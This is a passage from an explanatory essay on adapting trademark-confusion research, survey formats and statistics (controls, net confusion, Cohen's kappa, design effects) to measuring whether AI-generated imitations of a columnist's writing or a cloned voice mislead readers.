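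Judges may also infer bad faith when the defendant knew of the mark and chose a similar one. In the full sample, 58 of the 102 findings of bad faith relied at least partly on that inference. The same inference would treat almost every successful imitation by a language model as an attempt to deceive, because anyone who names the columnist in a prompt knows of her.

### What judges do with their lists

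Beebe began with 1,252 opinions and kept the 364 that did more than cite a test. He then removed reversed decisions and some types of dispute, such as counterfeiting, in which the answer is usually obvious. He tried to predict the results in the 192 injunction and trial opinions from the judges' findings on individual factors. Similarity alone correctly predicted 173 of them, or 90%, and adding closeness of the goods raised this to 96%. The owner won 102 of the 121 cases in which the judge found that similarity favoured confusion, and lost all of the other 71.

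The remaining factors tended to point the same way, a pattern Beebe called stampeding. Most judges must discuss every factor or risk reversal on appeal, and he argued that they decide based on a few and then adjust the others to fit. In 28 of 78 injunction opinions that found likely confusion, every factor the judge weighed favoured that finding. The effect was much weaker in opinions that found no likely confusion. Beebe drew on psychological research suggesting that a conclusion begins to influence how people see the evidence before they have finished reaching it, and he did not accuse the judges of dishonesty.

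These findings make it hard to defend adding the factors into one score. A total counts each factor as separate evidence, but many of them measure the same thing. Where a circuit's list included both the similarity of sales outlets and the closeness of the goods, judges reached identical findings on the two in 74% of the opinions. A total also lets a high score on one factor make up for a zero on another, but no owner won, however famous its mark, if the mark did not resemble the defendant's. Judges don't simply count factors either, since the side that won more of them lost in 18 of the 331 cases.

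The choice of list may matter too. Owners won 37% of the cases in the Second Circuit, where the Polaroid list originated, and 64% in the Ninth, but the two courts may have heard different kinds of disputes.

Beebe thought relying on a few strong factors was probably a sensible way to decide, and an evaluator might want to do the same. But his 90% measures how well one factor predicts a judge's ruling, and nobody knows how often the judges were right about whether the public was confused. Only 65 of the 331 opinions discussed a survey, and 34 accepted one as credible. Beebe described the test as "essentially a substitute for empirical work", an estimate of what a court would find if it could question every consumer. His count covers only opinions in two legal databases, and he coded all of them himself, which he acknowledged as a significant limitation.

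A later empirical study, *Trademark Confusion Revealed*, also reduced the list to a few factors, recommending a "potent trio" of actual confusion, similarity and competitive closeness. It proposed that AI systems could learn from such studies. Lim (2023), in *Trademark Confusion Simplified*, likewise looked to AI and experimental psychology to reduce bias and inconsistency in judges' use of the tests. An AI trained on past judicial opinions might well score outputs more consistently than people do, but it would be learning to predict judges' decisions, so it would repeat any mistakes they make about readers.

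### The library column in three versions

Suppose the same 700-word column appears on three websites. The first is a parody site with an obviously silly name and joke stories on either side of the column, which has no byline. The second looks like a local newspaper's site, and the column is still unsigned. The third is identical to the second except that the columnist's name is at the top of the column. About a third of the neighbours recognise her style, and most know her name.

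One rater scores each version on how likely people are to believe, mistakenly, that the imitated person wrote it. She gives each factor a 0 if it makes this mistake unlikely, a 2 if it makes it likely, and a 1 if it falls in between. The scores are invented to show the method.

| Factor | Parody site, unnamed | News-like site, unnamed | News-like site, her byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition by the audience | 1 | 1 | 2 |
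| Closeness to her work | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Setting | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lack of reader care | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Real mistakes | No data | No data | No data |
| Total out of 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The totals are misleading. The parody version gets more than half the available points, yet hardly anyone who notices the name of the site will think that the columnist wrote the piece. The setting almost entirely determines what these readers believe, regardless of how the law protects parody, and adding the other scores hides that. Recognition may even reduce confusion here rather than add to it, because a reader has to know her work to get the joke.

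The other two versions score only one point apart, but the column with her byline could mislead more people than the unsigned one. Anyone who believes the byline will think she wrote the column. Without it, readers would have to recognise her style, so if only a third of the neighbours know her style, at most about a third could be misled.

Approval needs a separate score sheet because a reader of the parody site may recognize the imitation and still suppose that the columnist agreed to it as a good sport, as with Woody Allen's double. The rater might then give the parody setting a score of 1 instead of 0.

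### When two raters disagree

A second rater could score the same column differently without being careless. If he has read the columnist for twenty years, he will notice that the piece is too kind to the bus company and give it 1 for closeness. The first rater, who prepared by reading three of her columns, gives it 2. They may also disagree about how careful readers are. *Likelihood of Confusion* (Bartow, 2004) criticised judges for tending to assume that consumers are naive and stupid, and argued that the law should presume all of them reasonably prudent. A rater who shares the judges' low opinion will give 2 for lack of care far more often than one who agrees with Bartow.

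Judge Jerome Frank saw the difficulty in 1948, when his court had to decide whether buyers would connect a brand of girdles with the magazine *Seventeen*. As Beebe recounts, Frank remarked in his dissent that no judge on the case was, or resembled, a teenage girl. He questioned some girls and their mothers and sisters, and they all told him that nobody could reasonably see a connection. His sample wasn't scientific, but he had asked people who might buy the girdles.

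Written examples of what earns a 0, 1 or 2 will remove some disagreements between raters. Each rater should score one factor across all the outputs before starting on the next, without seeing the prompts or the other rater's scores, so that their judgment on one factor is less likely to sway their scores on the others. Having different people score the text and the setting would be better still.

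The evaluator can then measure agreement. Suppose two raters each decide whether 100 outputs need a survey. Both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and they split on the other 20, with each saying yes to 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80%, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Each said yes 30% of the time, so if their answers were unrelated they would both say yes to 9% and both say no to 49%, which makes 58% agreement. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

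kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. These raters achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance, which is much less impressive than 80%. For scores of 0, 1 and 2, weighted kappa treats a two-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. The evaluator should calculate kappa for each factor, because two raters can give the same total while scoring the factors differently. She should also report the plain percentage, because kappa can be very low when nearly every output gets the same score.

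High agreement would not make the raters right. Two people who both underestimate the neighbours will agree with each other and be wrong together.

### Using the checklist to choose what to survey

The scores are guesses about readers, so they are best used to choose which outputs to test on readers. Simple thresholds suit this better than a total score. An evaluator testing whether readers think the columnist wrote an output could flag any output that carries her name, plus any unsigned output that closely resembles her work and is likely to reach people who know it.

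Suppose she has 500 outputs and can survey only 40. If she surveys only flagged ones, she won't find any misleading outputs the checklist missed. She could survey 30 of the flagged outputs and 10 chosen at random from the rest, then compare the share of respondents in each group who held the false belief. If the flagged outputs misled no larger a share than the others, the checklist failed and she should stop using it. If setting predicted the survey results and reader care added nothing to the prediction, she could drop reader care from the checklist.

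She should test any revised rule on new outputs. Beebe's most elaborate scheme used five factors to classify 97% of the opinions correctly, but he had ordered the factors to best fit those same opinions. A rule tuned this way usually does worse on new cases.

Ten random outputs are also too few to rule out a common problem. Even if none of them misled many readers, up to about a quarter of the unflagged outputs might, because a random ten would miss a problem that common about one time in twenty. With thirty, that upper limit falls to about a tenth.

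## Designing a survey for imitated text and voices

After using a checklist to pick out the columns worth testing, the evaluator still has to ask readers what they believe. Trademark lawyers have two standard survey formats for this, both named after products from 1970s lawsuits. In an Eveready survey, people see only the disputed item and say who they think made it. In a Squirt survey, they see or hear both sides' items and say whether they think the same company is behind them.

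### Lamps and batteries

Union Carbide made Eveready batteries and flashlights. In 1969 a smaller company called Ever-Ready began importing lamps and miniature bulbs under its own name, and Union Carbide sued. Its researchers showed 1,009 people a picture of an Ever-Ready lamp and asked who put it out, why they thought so, and what else that company put out. A second survey asked 1,014 people similar questions about a pack of bulbs.

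Only six people in the lamp survey named Union Carbide. Another 551 said the lamp's maker also made batteries or other products that Union Carbide sold, and the company counted all 557 (55%) as confused. The trial judge gave the surveys little weight, but in 1976 an appeals court reversed the decision. It held that people could be confused about the lamp without knowing Union Carbide's name, as long as they thought the lamp came from whoever made Eveready batteries.

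In a history of confusion surveys for The Trademark Reporter (2023), the trademark lawyer Jerre Swann calls the lamp survey the courts' "gold standard" but argues that it overstated confusion. The lamp had "Ever-Ready" printed on its base, and to most Americans those words meant batteries, so asking what else the maker sold could prompt people to say "batteries" whatever they believed about the lamp. The researchers did not use a comparison item, or control, to measure how many people answered that way out of habit.

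The court's point about names also applies to imitations. If a neighbour says that "the woman in the paper who's always on about the buses" wrote the library column, he has identified the columnist, even if he can't remember her name.

### Two fruit drinks

SquirtCo had sold a grapefruit soda called Squirt for about forty years when Seven-Up launched a lemonade called Quirst in 1978. *Squirtco v. Seven-Up Company* (McMillian, 1980) describes the two surveys that SquirtCo commissioned. In the Chicago survey, interviewers stopped women outside department stores and played them radio advertisements for Squirt, Quirst, a disinfectant and a cheese. Quirst was not on sale in the city. The interviewers then asked whether the same company or different companies put out Squirt and Quirst, and why the women thought so. Of 152 women, 51 (34%) said the same company, 84 said different companies and 17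 didn't know.

Both drinks were on sale in Phoenix, so interviewers there asked 476 women the same questions without playing any advertisements. Of these women, 110 (23%) said the same company, 161 said different companies and 205 didn't know. The trial judge then adjusted the count using the women's reasons. He kept only 61 of the "same company" answers and added 53 women who had said "different companies" but whose explanations struck him as confused, for a total of 114 (24%).

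Seven-Up objected that a question with two possible answers encouraged guessing. It also pointed out that the two drinks shared a bottler in Phoenix, so "put out by the same company" could be true in a sense, and that shoppers choose soft drinks by sight rather than sound. The appeals court still upheld the ban on the name Quirst, though McMillian wrote that the judges might well have decided differently if they had heard the case first. Swann ranks the surveys among the most flawed he has seen.

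Researchers have since improved the format. They usually show the claimant's item, take it away, and then present a line-up of the disputed item and several others. They also offer "don't know" as an answer, ask people not to guess, and give a separate group a control item.

### Choosing a format

An Eveready survey suits the library column because the neighbours see it on its own and can connect it with the columnist only from memory. The format fails if they have no memory of the columnist. Bruce Isaacson and Keith Botner, survey researchers writing in The Trademark Reporter (2021), distinguish unaided awareness (people name a brand when given only the type of product) from aided awareness (they recognise the brand when someone mentions it). They found that an Eveready survey can detect confusion with a brand that few people name unprompted. They call the result "a foregone conclusion"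 if few people even recognise the brand.

Another researcher, Hal Poret, has argued that an Eveready survey does not always require awareness. According to Swann, Poret found 25% confusion between Kix cereal and an invented snack bar called Kixx, although only 3% of people named Kix unprompted. That doesn't contradict Isaacson and Botner if many shoppers recognise Kix when they see it, which seems likely. An evaluator testing an imitation needs to know how many people recognise the style or voice, since many neighbours may know the columnist's name without having read her.

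A Squirt survey gives respondents the knowledge they lack by having them read a genuine column first, but they may then see a connection they would never have made at home. Swann describes a dispute over *The Book of Virtues* and *The Children's Book of Virtues* in which one side's Squirt survey found 36% confusion, the other's Eveready-type survey found 6.6%, and the judge gave neither much weight. In another case, 35% of respondents thought that Workforce socks, sold at Sears, and Workforce jeans, sold at Gap, came from the same company. The survey researcher Hans Zeisel, working for Gap, put the real likelihood of confusion below 1%, because few shoppers knew either brand or would come across both.

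The Squirt format is therefore appropriate only if people encounter the genuine work and the imitation close together. A music service might play a singer's recording and then an AI track in the same voice, or the neighbourhood website might republish the columnist's real work alongside the imitation. In such a survey, the line-up should include several lively columns about local affairs. If the others were all match reports, the library column would stand out. A judge criticised a 1986 survey for this problem, saying that one food processor stood out "like a bearded man in a lineup with four clean-shaven men". Showing the columns one at a time also helps, because people who see a whole line-up tend to pick the one most similar to the genuine column.

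### Finding the right readers

The survey should sample people who would come across the imitation. Recruiting the columnist's regular readers instead would repeat the mistake the owner of Domino sugar made when it sued Domino's Pizza. Its researchers questioned women who did their household's food shopping, and 71% said the pizza company also made sugar. The court rejected the survey because it should have covered likely pizza buyers. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), written for federal judges, gives the similar example of testing a running shoe's design on people at running events, who know far more about running shoes than most buyers do.

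For the library column, the evaluator could recruit adults from across the city and keep those who had visited the neighbourhood website in the past month. She should ask them to pick the local websites they use from a list, without saying which one the survey concerns. She should not ask whether they read the columnist, because that would make them think of the columnist's name. Diamond and colleagues warn that even an indirect screening question can influence later answers. In one case, researchers asked doctors which drugs they prescribed and then what the letters XL brought to mind. The court thought the first question had steered the doctors towards naming a drug.

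The evaluator needs a separate group to measure how many neighbours recognise the columnist's style. Showing her genuine columns to respondents in the main survey before the imitation would reveal what the survey is about, and if they see the columns afterwards, the imitation will already have reminded some of them of her.

Most trademark surveys now use online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for payment. According to Diamond and colleagues, these panels are generally good enough for comparing groups randomly shown different versions, but less reliable for estimating the exact percentage of a population that holds a belief. If a panel has only a few members in a neighbourhood, the evaluator could send invitations by post to local addresses.

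### Sampling outputs and recreating the setting

If the dispute is about the column that the man posted, the evaluator should test that column. If she wants to know how often a model's imitations mislead, she needs a sample of its output, because the model will write a different column each time. She might collect twenty prompts that users could plausibly write, run each one three times, and draw twelve of the sixty columns at random before reading any of them. She should record the exact prompts, the model version and the settings. She will learn more about the model from twelve columns with thirty readers each than from one column with 360 readers, since that one column might be unusually good or bad.

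Each respondent should read one column as it would appear on the website, with the same layout, neighbouring items and notices, because a plain document would remove clues that real readers have. The instructions should ask people to read as they normally would, because someone told to read carefully may notice that the piece is too kind to the bus company.

Survey experts disagree about whether to remove the item before asking questions. Critics say that leaving it in view turns the survey into a reading test, and that removing it turns the survey into a memory test. Swann decides based on how people encounter the product, so he would leave an expensive lamp in front of respondents but remove something that shoppers only glance at. By the same reasoning, readers of the library column should be able to scroll back up, while listeners should hear a radio advertisement once, at ordinary broadcast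 quality.

### A question sequence for the library column

The questions below are for later readers of the unsigned column. Respondents answer the first questions in their own words and cannot go back to change earlier answers. In the introduction, they read that "don't know" is a perfectly good answer and that they should not guess.

| | Question | Answers | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who, if anyone, do you think wrote this column? | Own words, or "don't know" | Authorship belief |
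| 2 | What makes you say that? | Own words | Help in interpreting answer 1 |
| 3 | Do you think anyone besides the person who posted this column approved it or gave permission for it, or do you think nobody else did? | Someone else did, nobody else did, or "don't know" | Whether the respondent has any approval belief |
| 4 | If someone else did: who, and what makes you say that? | Own words, or "don't know" | Approval belief |
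| 5 | Which of these people, if any, do you think wrote this column? | Four local writers in random order, including the columnist; someone else; or "don't know" | Authorship belief after prompting |
| 6 | Which of these people, if any, do you think approved this column or gave permission for it? | The same list | Approval belief after prompting |
| 7 | Which is closest to what you think? | A person wrote it without AI; a person wrote it with help from AI; an AI program wrote it; or "don't know" | Suspicion of AI once the survey has raised it |

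Questions 5 and 6 will identify some people who believe that the columnist wrote or approved the piece but couldn't recall her unprompted. They will also lead some people to guess, because her name is on the screen, so the evaluator should report these answers separately from the answers to questions 1 and 4.

She should first try the questions on a few people and ask how they understood them. Diamond and colleagues cite a survey that asked how often people ate butter, in which some respondents counted margarine as butter. A neighbour might say that the website's editor "approved" the column, which could be true, just as Squirt and Quirst really did share a bottler. Another might say that the man "wrote" it because he wrote the prompt. For a cloned voice, "Who, if anyone, do you think is speaking?" is a better question than "Whose voice is this?", because someone who knows that the voice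 is a clone may still answer the second with the original speaker's name.

Question 3 asks whether anyone gave permission, not whether the man had to get it. In the 1990s, one federal judge in New York accepted "had to" questions, while another objected that they asked consumers about the law. Question 3 only partly avoids this problem, because respondents' beliefs about the law may still affect their answers. In a 2023 case about a dog toy that parodied a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that some respondents may wrongly assume that every parody needs permission. Swann replies that parodists are responsible for making clear that the brand's owner is not involved.

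An evaluator can count such respondents without settling that argument. A neighbour who says "she must have agreed, you can't just copy someone" is wrong about what the columnist did, whatever his reason. But the evaluator should also report how many people gave this reason, because a control will not remove their answers. Readers of a control column that doesn't remind them of her have no reason to wonder whether she gave permission.

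### Reasons and coding

Respondents' explanations help clarify what they meant. For example, "She always ends with somebody in a queue" suggests that a respondent recognised one of the columnist's habits. In the Ever-Ready bulb survey, about 600 people named the brand as the maker because the pack said so, which showed that they were reading the label.

However, people's explanations are poor evidence of what caused their beliefs. In the same issue of The Trademark Reporter, the lawyer R. Charles Henn draws on psychological research going back to a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They found that people often can't observe what influenced their judgments, so they offer a plausible theory when asked. For example, a neighbour may credit the remark in the queue when the short opening sentences had already convinced him. To find out which features matter, the evaluator has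 to change the column and see whether the answers change. She also shouldn't use explanations to overrule answers, as the trial judge did with the 53 women in Phoenix.

Two people should sort the written answers into categories without knowing which version each respondent read. They should code the answers to question 1 before they see the reasons, since a mention of the queue would reveal that the respondent had read the imitation. They need written rules for cases like these:

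- "Someone doing a decent impression of her" expresses no false belief about the columnist.
- "It's hers, he's copied it from the paper without asking" expresses an authorship belief but no approval belief.
- "A chatbot, but she must be in on it" expresses an approval belief but no authorship belief.

Some people will hold both beliefs, so the evaluator should keep each person's answers together to avoid counting anyone twice. A developer that pays for the survey can help choose the questions, but its staff should not contact respondents or code answers. Diamond and colleagues recommend similar limits on lawyers and also advise keeping respondents and interviewers unaware of a survey's purpose and sponsor.

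### Leading questions and AI

A leading question suggests its own answer. When Universal sued Nintendo over the video game *Donkey Kong*, Universal's survey asked whether the game had the approval of the people who produce the *King Kong* films. The appeals court called this "an obvious leading question". It prompted people to consider the film-makers even if they had never thought about them before. Asking neighbours whether the columnist approved the library column would have the same effect. Adding "in any way" would make this worse by inviting people to search for even remote connections. Asking what the column "brings to mind" would also inflate the result by counting people who had only noticed the resemblance.

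"Did AI write this?" is also a leading question, and here it could make an imitation look harmless. Suppose a neighbour takes the column for the columnist's work until the survey mentions AI. He then looks again, finds it a bit mechanical, and answers that a machine wrote it. The survey would miss the false belief he held before the question. Mentioning AI early might also make people think of licensing deals, and so make them more likely to believe that the columnist approved the column. Neighbours who suspected AI on their own should stay in the results, since their suspicion is part of how people read now.

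The AI question therefore comes last, and the invitation should describe a study of local websites rather than of AI. Even the first question is not perfectly neutral, because "Who wrote this?" implies a person and "who or what" suggests a machine. The evaluator could give each wording to half of a pilot group and see whether the answers differ. To interpret the answers to question 7, she also needs a control group that reads a column by a human writer, because some people will now say "AI" about almost anything.

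After the survey, whoever runs it should tell respondents that a chatbot wrote the column and that the columnist had nothing to do with it, so that the survey doesn't leave them misled.

### Choosing a control for style

Some respondents will name the columnist whatever they read, perhaps because she is the only local writer they can think of. A control measures how many do this. Zeisel used one in a dispute between the cooking sprays Pam and Pan-Lite. He showed shoppers photographs of six groceries, including Pan-Lite, and asked them to recall the brands. Of those who recalled a brand for the cooking spray, 45% said Pam, which was not among the six. When he replaced Pan-Lite with a different competitor, 7% still said Pam, presumably because it was the market leader.

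A good control keeps everything except the feature being tested. For the library column, the evaluator would randomly assign people to one of several versions, all unsigned and on the same web page. The percentages in this table are invented.

| What the group reads | Share naming the columnist as the writer |
|---|---|
| The imitation | 30% |
| The same facts and argument in neutral prose | 5% |
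| The same neutral prose with her bus feud left in | 15% |
| The same facts and argument in another writer's style | 9% |
| A genuine column by her | 38% |

Net confusion is the percentage for the imitation minus the percentage for the control. With the plain neutral version as the control, it is 25%. With the version that keeps the bus feud, it falls to 15%, although the imitation misled just as many people. Ten percent of readers named the columnist because of the feud, but the subtraction removes them as if they had been guessing. A court found a similar fault in a survey for Maker's Mark, whose bourbon bottles have a dripping red wax seal. The control bottle had a red wax seal without drips, and that seal might have caused confusion too.

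A control can remove too many features. When the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness sued a gym called 24/7 Fitness, its expert rejected a control that advertised round-the-clock opening because that was the characteristic at issue. The court thought such a control would have been better, since the chain had accepted that other gyms could use similar words. Similarly, if the plan to close the library also affects a bus route, any local writer might mention the bus company, so the control can mention it too. The evaluator should decide before the survey which features belong to the imitation and which belong to the story. If a feature could arguably belong to either, she can run one control with it and one without it, and report both results.

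Neutral prose is also a weak control because it may read like a council notice, so respondents may not think of columnists at all. A column in another writer's style is as lively as the imitation, and in the table 9% of its readers name the columnist, compared with 5% for neutral prose. Subtracting that 9% leaves net confusion of 21%, which is probably the fairest of the three figures. The other writer should be someone the neighbours don't know. If they recognised him, they would name him instead of guessing the columnist, and the control would underestimate guessing. His style also shouldn't share the columnist's habits, such as ending on an overheard remark.

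None of these controls shows which part of the imitation misled people. In a lawsuit over the packaging of Kind snack bars, the claimant's control had none of the six design elements that the claimant said a rival had copied. The court agreed with the rival's expert that the survey could not separate the effect of one element from the combined effect of all six. To test the remark in the queue, the evaluator would need another version of the imitation with only that remark removed.

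The recognition rate for the columnist's genuine column is a benchmark rather than a control, so the evaluator should not subtract it from the imitation's rate. If only 38% of readers recognise the columnist's own work without her name, an imitation that 30% attribute to her is very convincing. The genuine figure is not a strict upper limit, because an imitation can exaggerate a writer's habits, and readers may recognise the exaggerated version more easily than the original. To include a genuine column, the evaluator would need the columnist's permission and, ideally, a piece she has never published.

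For a cloned voice, the equivalent control is the same script in a different synthetic voice of similar age, accent and sound quality. In the Tom Waits case, the second singer's recording of the Doritos song could have served as a control if he sang in his own voice. But a survey using it would have understated false endorsement, because the song also imitated Waits's style.

### People whom few would recognise

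Suppose someone clones a school secretary's voice and uses it to leave messages for parents. Perhaps fifty people in a city of 100,000 would know her voice. A random sample of 1,000 residents would include an average of 0.5 people who know it, so an Eveready survey would almost certainly find negligible confusion. That result would be accurate for the city as a whole, but it wouldn't show whether the messages misled the parents who received them.

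Such a result is often acceptable in trademark law because the law concerns the buying public. When the owners of Lutèce, a New York restaurant, sued over a perfume of the same name, only 1.3% of women in a survey knew of the restaurant, and the court found confusion unlikely. A Squirt survey would not solve the problem in the secretary's case either. Strangers could hear her real voice and then the clone, but their answers would mostly show how similar the two sounded to someone who had just heard both.

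A small test among people who know the secretary could be more informative. With her consent, the school could invite 24 parents and colleagues to a study of telephone messages without mentioning her. Each would hear three messages and say who, if anyone, they thought was speaking. For 12 participants chosen at random, one message would use the clone. The other 12 would hear that message in a different synthetic voice. Suppose 9 of the first 12 named the secretary and only 1 of the other 12 did. If the choice of voice made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

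This would be good evidence that the clone can convince people who know her that she is speaking. It would not show what percentage of the general public would be fooled, and it would give only a rough estimate for her acquaintances. Those who volunteer may know her better than those who don't, and a test can't reproduce the alarm of an urgent message about one's own child. A negative result would need even more caution, because a clone that fools one acquaintance in ten would still have more than a one-in-four chance of fooling none of the 12 listeners.

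## Calculating net confusion and judging what the figure means

Once two coders have sorted the answers, the evaluator can calculate the percentage of each group that named the columnist. Net confusion is the test group's percentage minus the control group's. In a hypothetical test, 300 neighbours in the test group read the imitation, and 96 of them (32%) named her as its author, its approver or both. Another 300 in the control group read a column about the same library plan in a different writer's style, and 42 of them (14%) named her. Net confusion is 32 − 14 = 18 percentage points.

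### What the subtraction removes

The subtraction removes guesses and also much of the effect of bad wording, because both groups answered the same questions. This can matter a great deal with yes/no questions, because some people agree with whatever a question suggests. Diamond and colleagues estimated that this tendency inflated results by about 10% across several studies.

The noise measured by the control group can be as large as the net confusion. In a 2009 dispute between CytoSport and Vital Pharmaceuticals, 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group gave answers counted as confused, so net confusion was 25.4%. *Trademark and Deceptive Advertising Surveys* (Diamond and Swann, 2012), a legal handbook, mentions a control group in which more than 40% named a dominant brand. It also cites a Squirt survey with 80% confusion in both groups. Without a control group, the side that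 paid for that survey could have presented the full 80% to the judge as confusion.

Net confusion estimates the percentage of readers who are wrong because of the imitation, not the percentage who are wrong overall. In the library example, 32% hold a false belief about the column. The imitated style accounts for 18 points of that, and the other 14 are people who would have named the columnist anyway. The 18 may slightly understate the style's effect, because some of that 14% may also have found the imitation convincing. If the style works equally well on everyone, it misled 18 of the 86 in every hundred who would not otherwise have named her, or about 21%. The evaluator should therefore publish the 32% and the 14% as well as the difference.

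She should also separate the two beliefs:

| Belief about the columnist | Imitation | Control | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrote it | 66 (22%) | 33 (11%) | 11 points |
| She approved it | 48 (16%) | 15 (5%) | 11 points |
| Both | 18 (6%) | 6 (2%) | 4 points |
| At least one | 96 (32%) | 42 (14%) | 18 points |

Adding the first two net figures gives 22 rather than 18, because it double-counts people who hold both beliefs. A court may have made this mistake with a 1973 survey about Steinway and Grotrian-Steinweg pianos. In that survey, 7.7% of respondents saw a business connection between the two makers and 8.5% confused their names. A later ruling described this as at least 15% confusion, although the original opinion did not make clear how many people did both.

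### The interval around 18 points

Another 600 neighbours would have given slightly different answers. The standard error measures how far a result like this typically strays from the true value by chance:

standard error = √(0.32 × 0.68 / 300 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 300) ≈ 0.0336

95% interval = 0.18 ± 1.96 × 0.0336 ≈ 0.114 to 0.246

Net confusion for this column is therefore 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 11.4 to 24.6. If the evaluator repeated the survey many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of them would contain the true figure. The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias from leading questions or a control that removed too much.

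Whether 18 points is a lot depends partly on how many people would recognise the columnist's own work. Suppose a third group of 300 reads a genuine column without her name, and 180 of them (60%) name her. That is 46 points above the control, so the imitation's margin over the control is 18/46, or 39%, of the genuine column's. The interval for this ratio is wide, from about 26% to 53%, because all three percentages are uncertain.

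The ratio helps separate the quality of an imitation from the fame of its subject. If only half as many neighbours knew the columnist's work, net confusion might fall to 9 points and recognition of the genuine column to 23 points above control, but the ratio would still be 39%. Without the ratio, a developer comparing imitations of a famous writer and an obscure one would probably conclude that its model was worse at imitating the obscure one.

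### From one column to a model

The interval of 11.4 to 24.6 applies only to the column that the man posted. To judge the chatbot, the evaluator has to test a sample of its columns and calculate an interval that allows for the differences between them.

Suppose that she tests 20 columns with 15 readers each, and that 96 of the 300 readers again name the columnist. Readers of the same column will tend to give similar answers, since an unusually good imitation will lead many of them to name her. Their 15 answers therefore carry less information than answers from 15 people who each read a different column. The usual measure of this similarity is the intra-class correlation, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the proportion of total variance due to differences between groups. Here the groups are the columns, and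 the correlation is 0.05. Even a correlation this small means that the true percentage for an individual column typically lies about 10 points above or below the average of 32%.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much precision such grouping costs. His design effect is the factor by which it multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (readers per column − 1) × correlation = 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7

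The interval widens by a factor of about 1.3, the square root of 1.7. The 300 readers give only about as much precision as 176 people who had each read a different column.

A single control column might happen to sound like the columnist or nothing like her, so the evaluator should also produce 20 control columns, one on the subject of each imitation, and give each to 15 readers. Net confusion is still 18 points, but with the same design effect in both groups, the interval is now about 9.4 to 26.6.

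If she had instead tested one imitation and one control with 300 readers each, the design effect would be nearly 16. Each group would provide only about as much evidence about the chatbot as 19 independent readers, and the interval would run from about −8 to 44. She would not know this, because she cannot estimate how much columns vary when she has only one of each kind.

Recruiting more readers for the same 20 columns soon adds little. With 100 readers per column, she would have to pay 2,000 people in each group, who would provide about as much information as 336 independent readers. Sixty columns with five readers each would require 300 people per group and provide as much information as 250 independent readers. The second design is much better value, since a chatbot can write 60 columns in minutes.

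Developers make the same mistake with other tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that test prompts often come from a modest number of templates. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a test of 1,000 prompts gives about as much information as 526 independent ones. For benchmarks with several answers to each question, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the standard error from one average per question, which here would mean one percentage per column. A software library described in *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups instead. The evaluator would draw 20 imitations at random from her 20, allowing repeats, do the same with the controls, recalculate net confusion, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results would be her confidence interval.

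None of these methods works very well with only 20 columns. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a statistical test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. An evaluator who estimated the correlation from 20 columns could easily get 0.05 when the true value was 0.10, and a correlation of 0.10 would widen the interval to between 7.8 and 28.2.

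### Where the 15% figure came from

Lawyers often treat 15% as the level at which a survey shows likely confusion. The number comes mainly from *James Burrough Limited and Kobrand Corporation v. Sign of the Beefeater, Inc* (Markey, 1976), in which the maker of Beefeater gin sued a restaurant chain called Sign of the Beefeater. In the gin maker's survey, interviewers showed the restaurant's sign to people who lived within five miles of a planned branch near Chicago and asked who they believed was "sponsoring or promoting" it. Of 492 respondents, 74 (15%) mentioned Beefeater gin, or Beefeater together with some other drink. Another 37 mentioned gin or other alcohol but not Beefeater.

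The trial judge thought this proved only that a small percentage of people think of the gin when they see the word. Markey, writing for the appeals court, replied that the question had asked about sponsorship, and that 15% of everyone who goes to restaurants was not small. But he added that the necessary percentage "may vary from case to case". The restaurant had also not yet presented its evidence, because the trial judge had ruled for the restaurant as soon as the gin maker finished. Markey left the restaurant free to challenge the survey when the case went back to the trial court.

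Other judges then cited the Beefeater survey's 15%. In the Squirt case, McMillian listed it in support of his view that about 25% was enough. In *Exxon Corporation v. Texas Motor Exchange of Houston, Inc*, decided the same year, Johnson (1980) called a survey with about 15% "strong evidence" of likely confusion between Exxon and a car repair business called Texon. The survey's 515 respondents looked at a photograph of a Texon sign and said what first came to mind. Johnson accepted that such questions alone are little more than word association, but thought that follow-up questions about the sign had solved the problem. He also relied on the fame of Exxon's name and the similar design of the signs.

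The opinions in the Beefeater and Exxon cases report no control group, so their 15% is a gross figure, meaning it still includes noise. The missing control probably mattered less in the Beefeater case, because few people would have named a brand of gin as the sponsor of a restaurant called the Sign of the Lion. But Exxon was one of the best-known oil companies in the country, and some drivers might have named it when shown any garage sign. A control also would not have answered the Beefeater trial judge's objection, because the word on the sign causes both real confusion and mere reminders of the gin.

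The difference between gross and net figures mattered when the retailer 1-800 Contacts sued a rival, Lens.com, over advertisements that appeared when people searched for 1-800's name. In 1-800's survey, about 19% of the test groups and 11.9% of the control group connected a Lens.com advertisement with 1-800, for average net confusion of 7.4%. The company argued that this was enough because judges had accepted low percentages in the past without subtracting any noise, so the true level of confusion in those cases must have been even lower. The appeals court was not persuaded. Tushnet explains in *Initial interest confusion is dead, long live IIC?* (2013) that the true figures in the old cases were "X minus Y", and nobody can now find out how large Y, the noise, was. The court thought that a very good survey with net confusion above 7% might support a claim alongside other supporting evidence,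 but that 7% was generally too low without it.

Tushnet suggests that courts arguably shouldn't take percentages from the old surveys, which seems right. An evaluator can't directly compare her net 18 points with the gin maker's 15%, because that figure is gross. Using her gross 32% instead would count the neighbours who would have named the columnist whatever they read.

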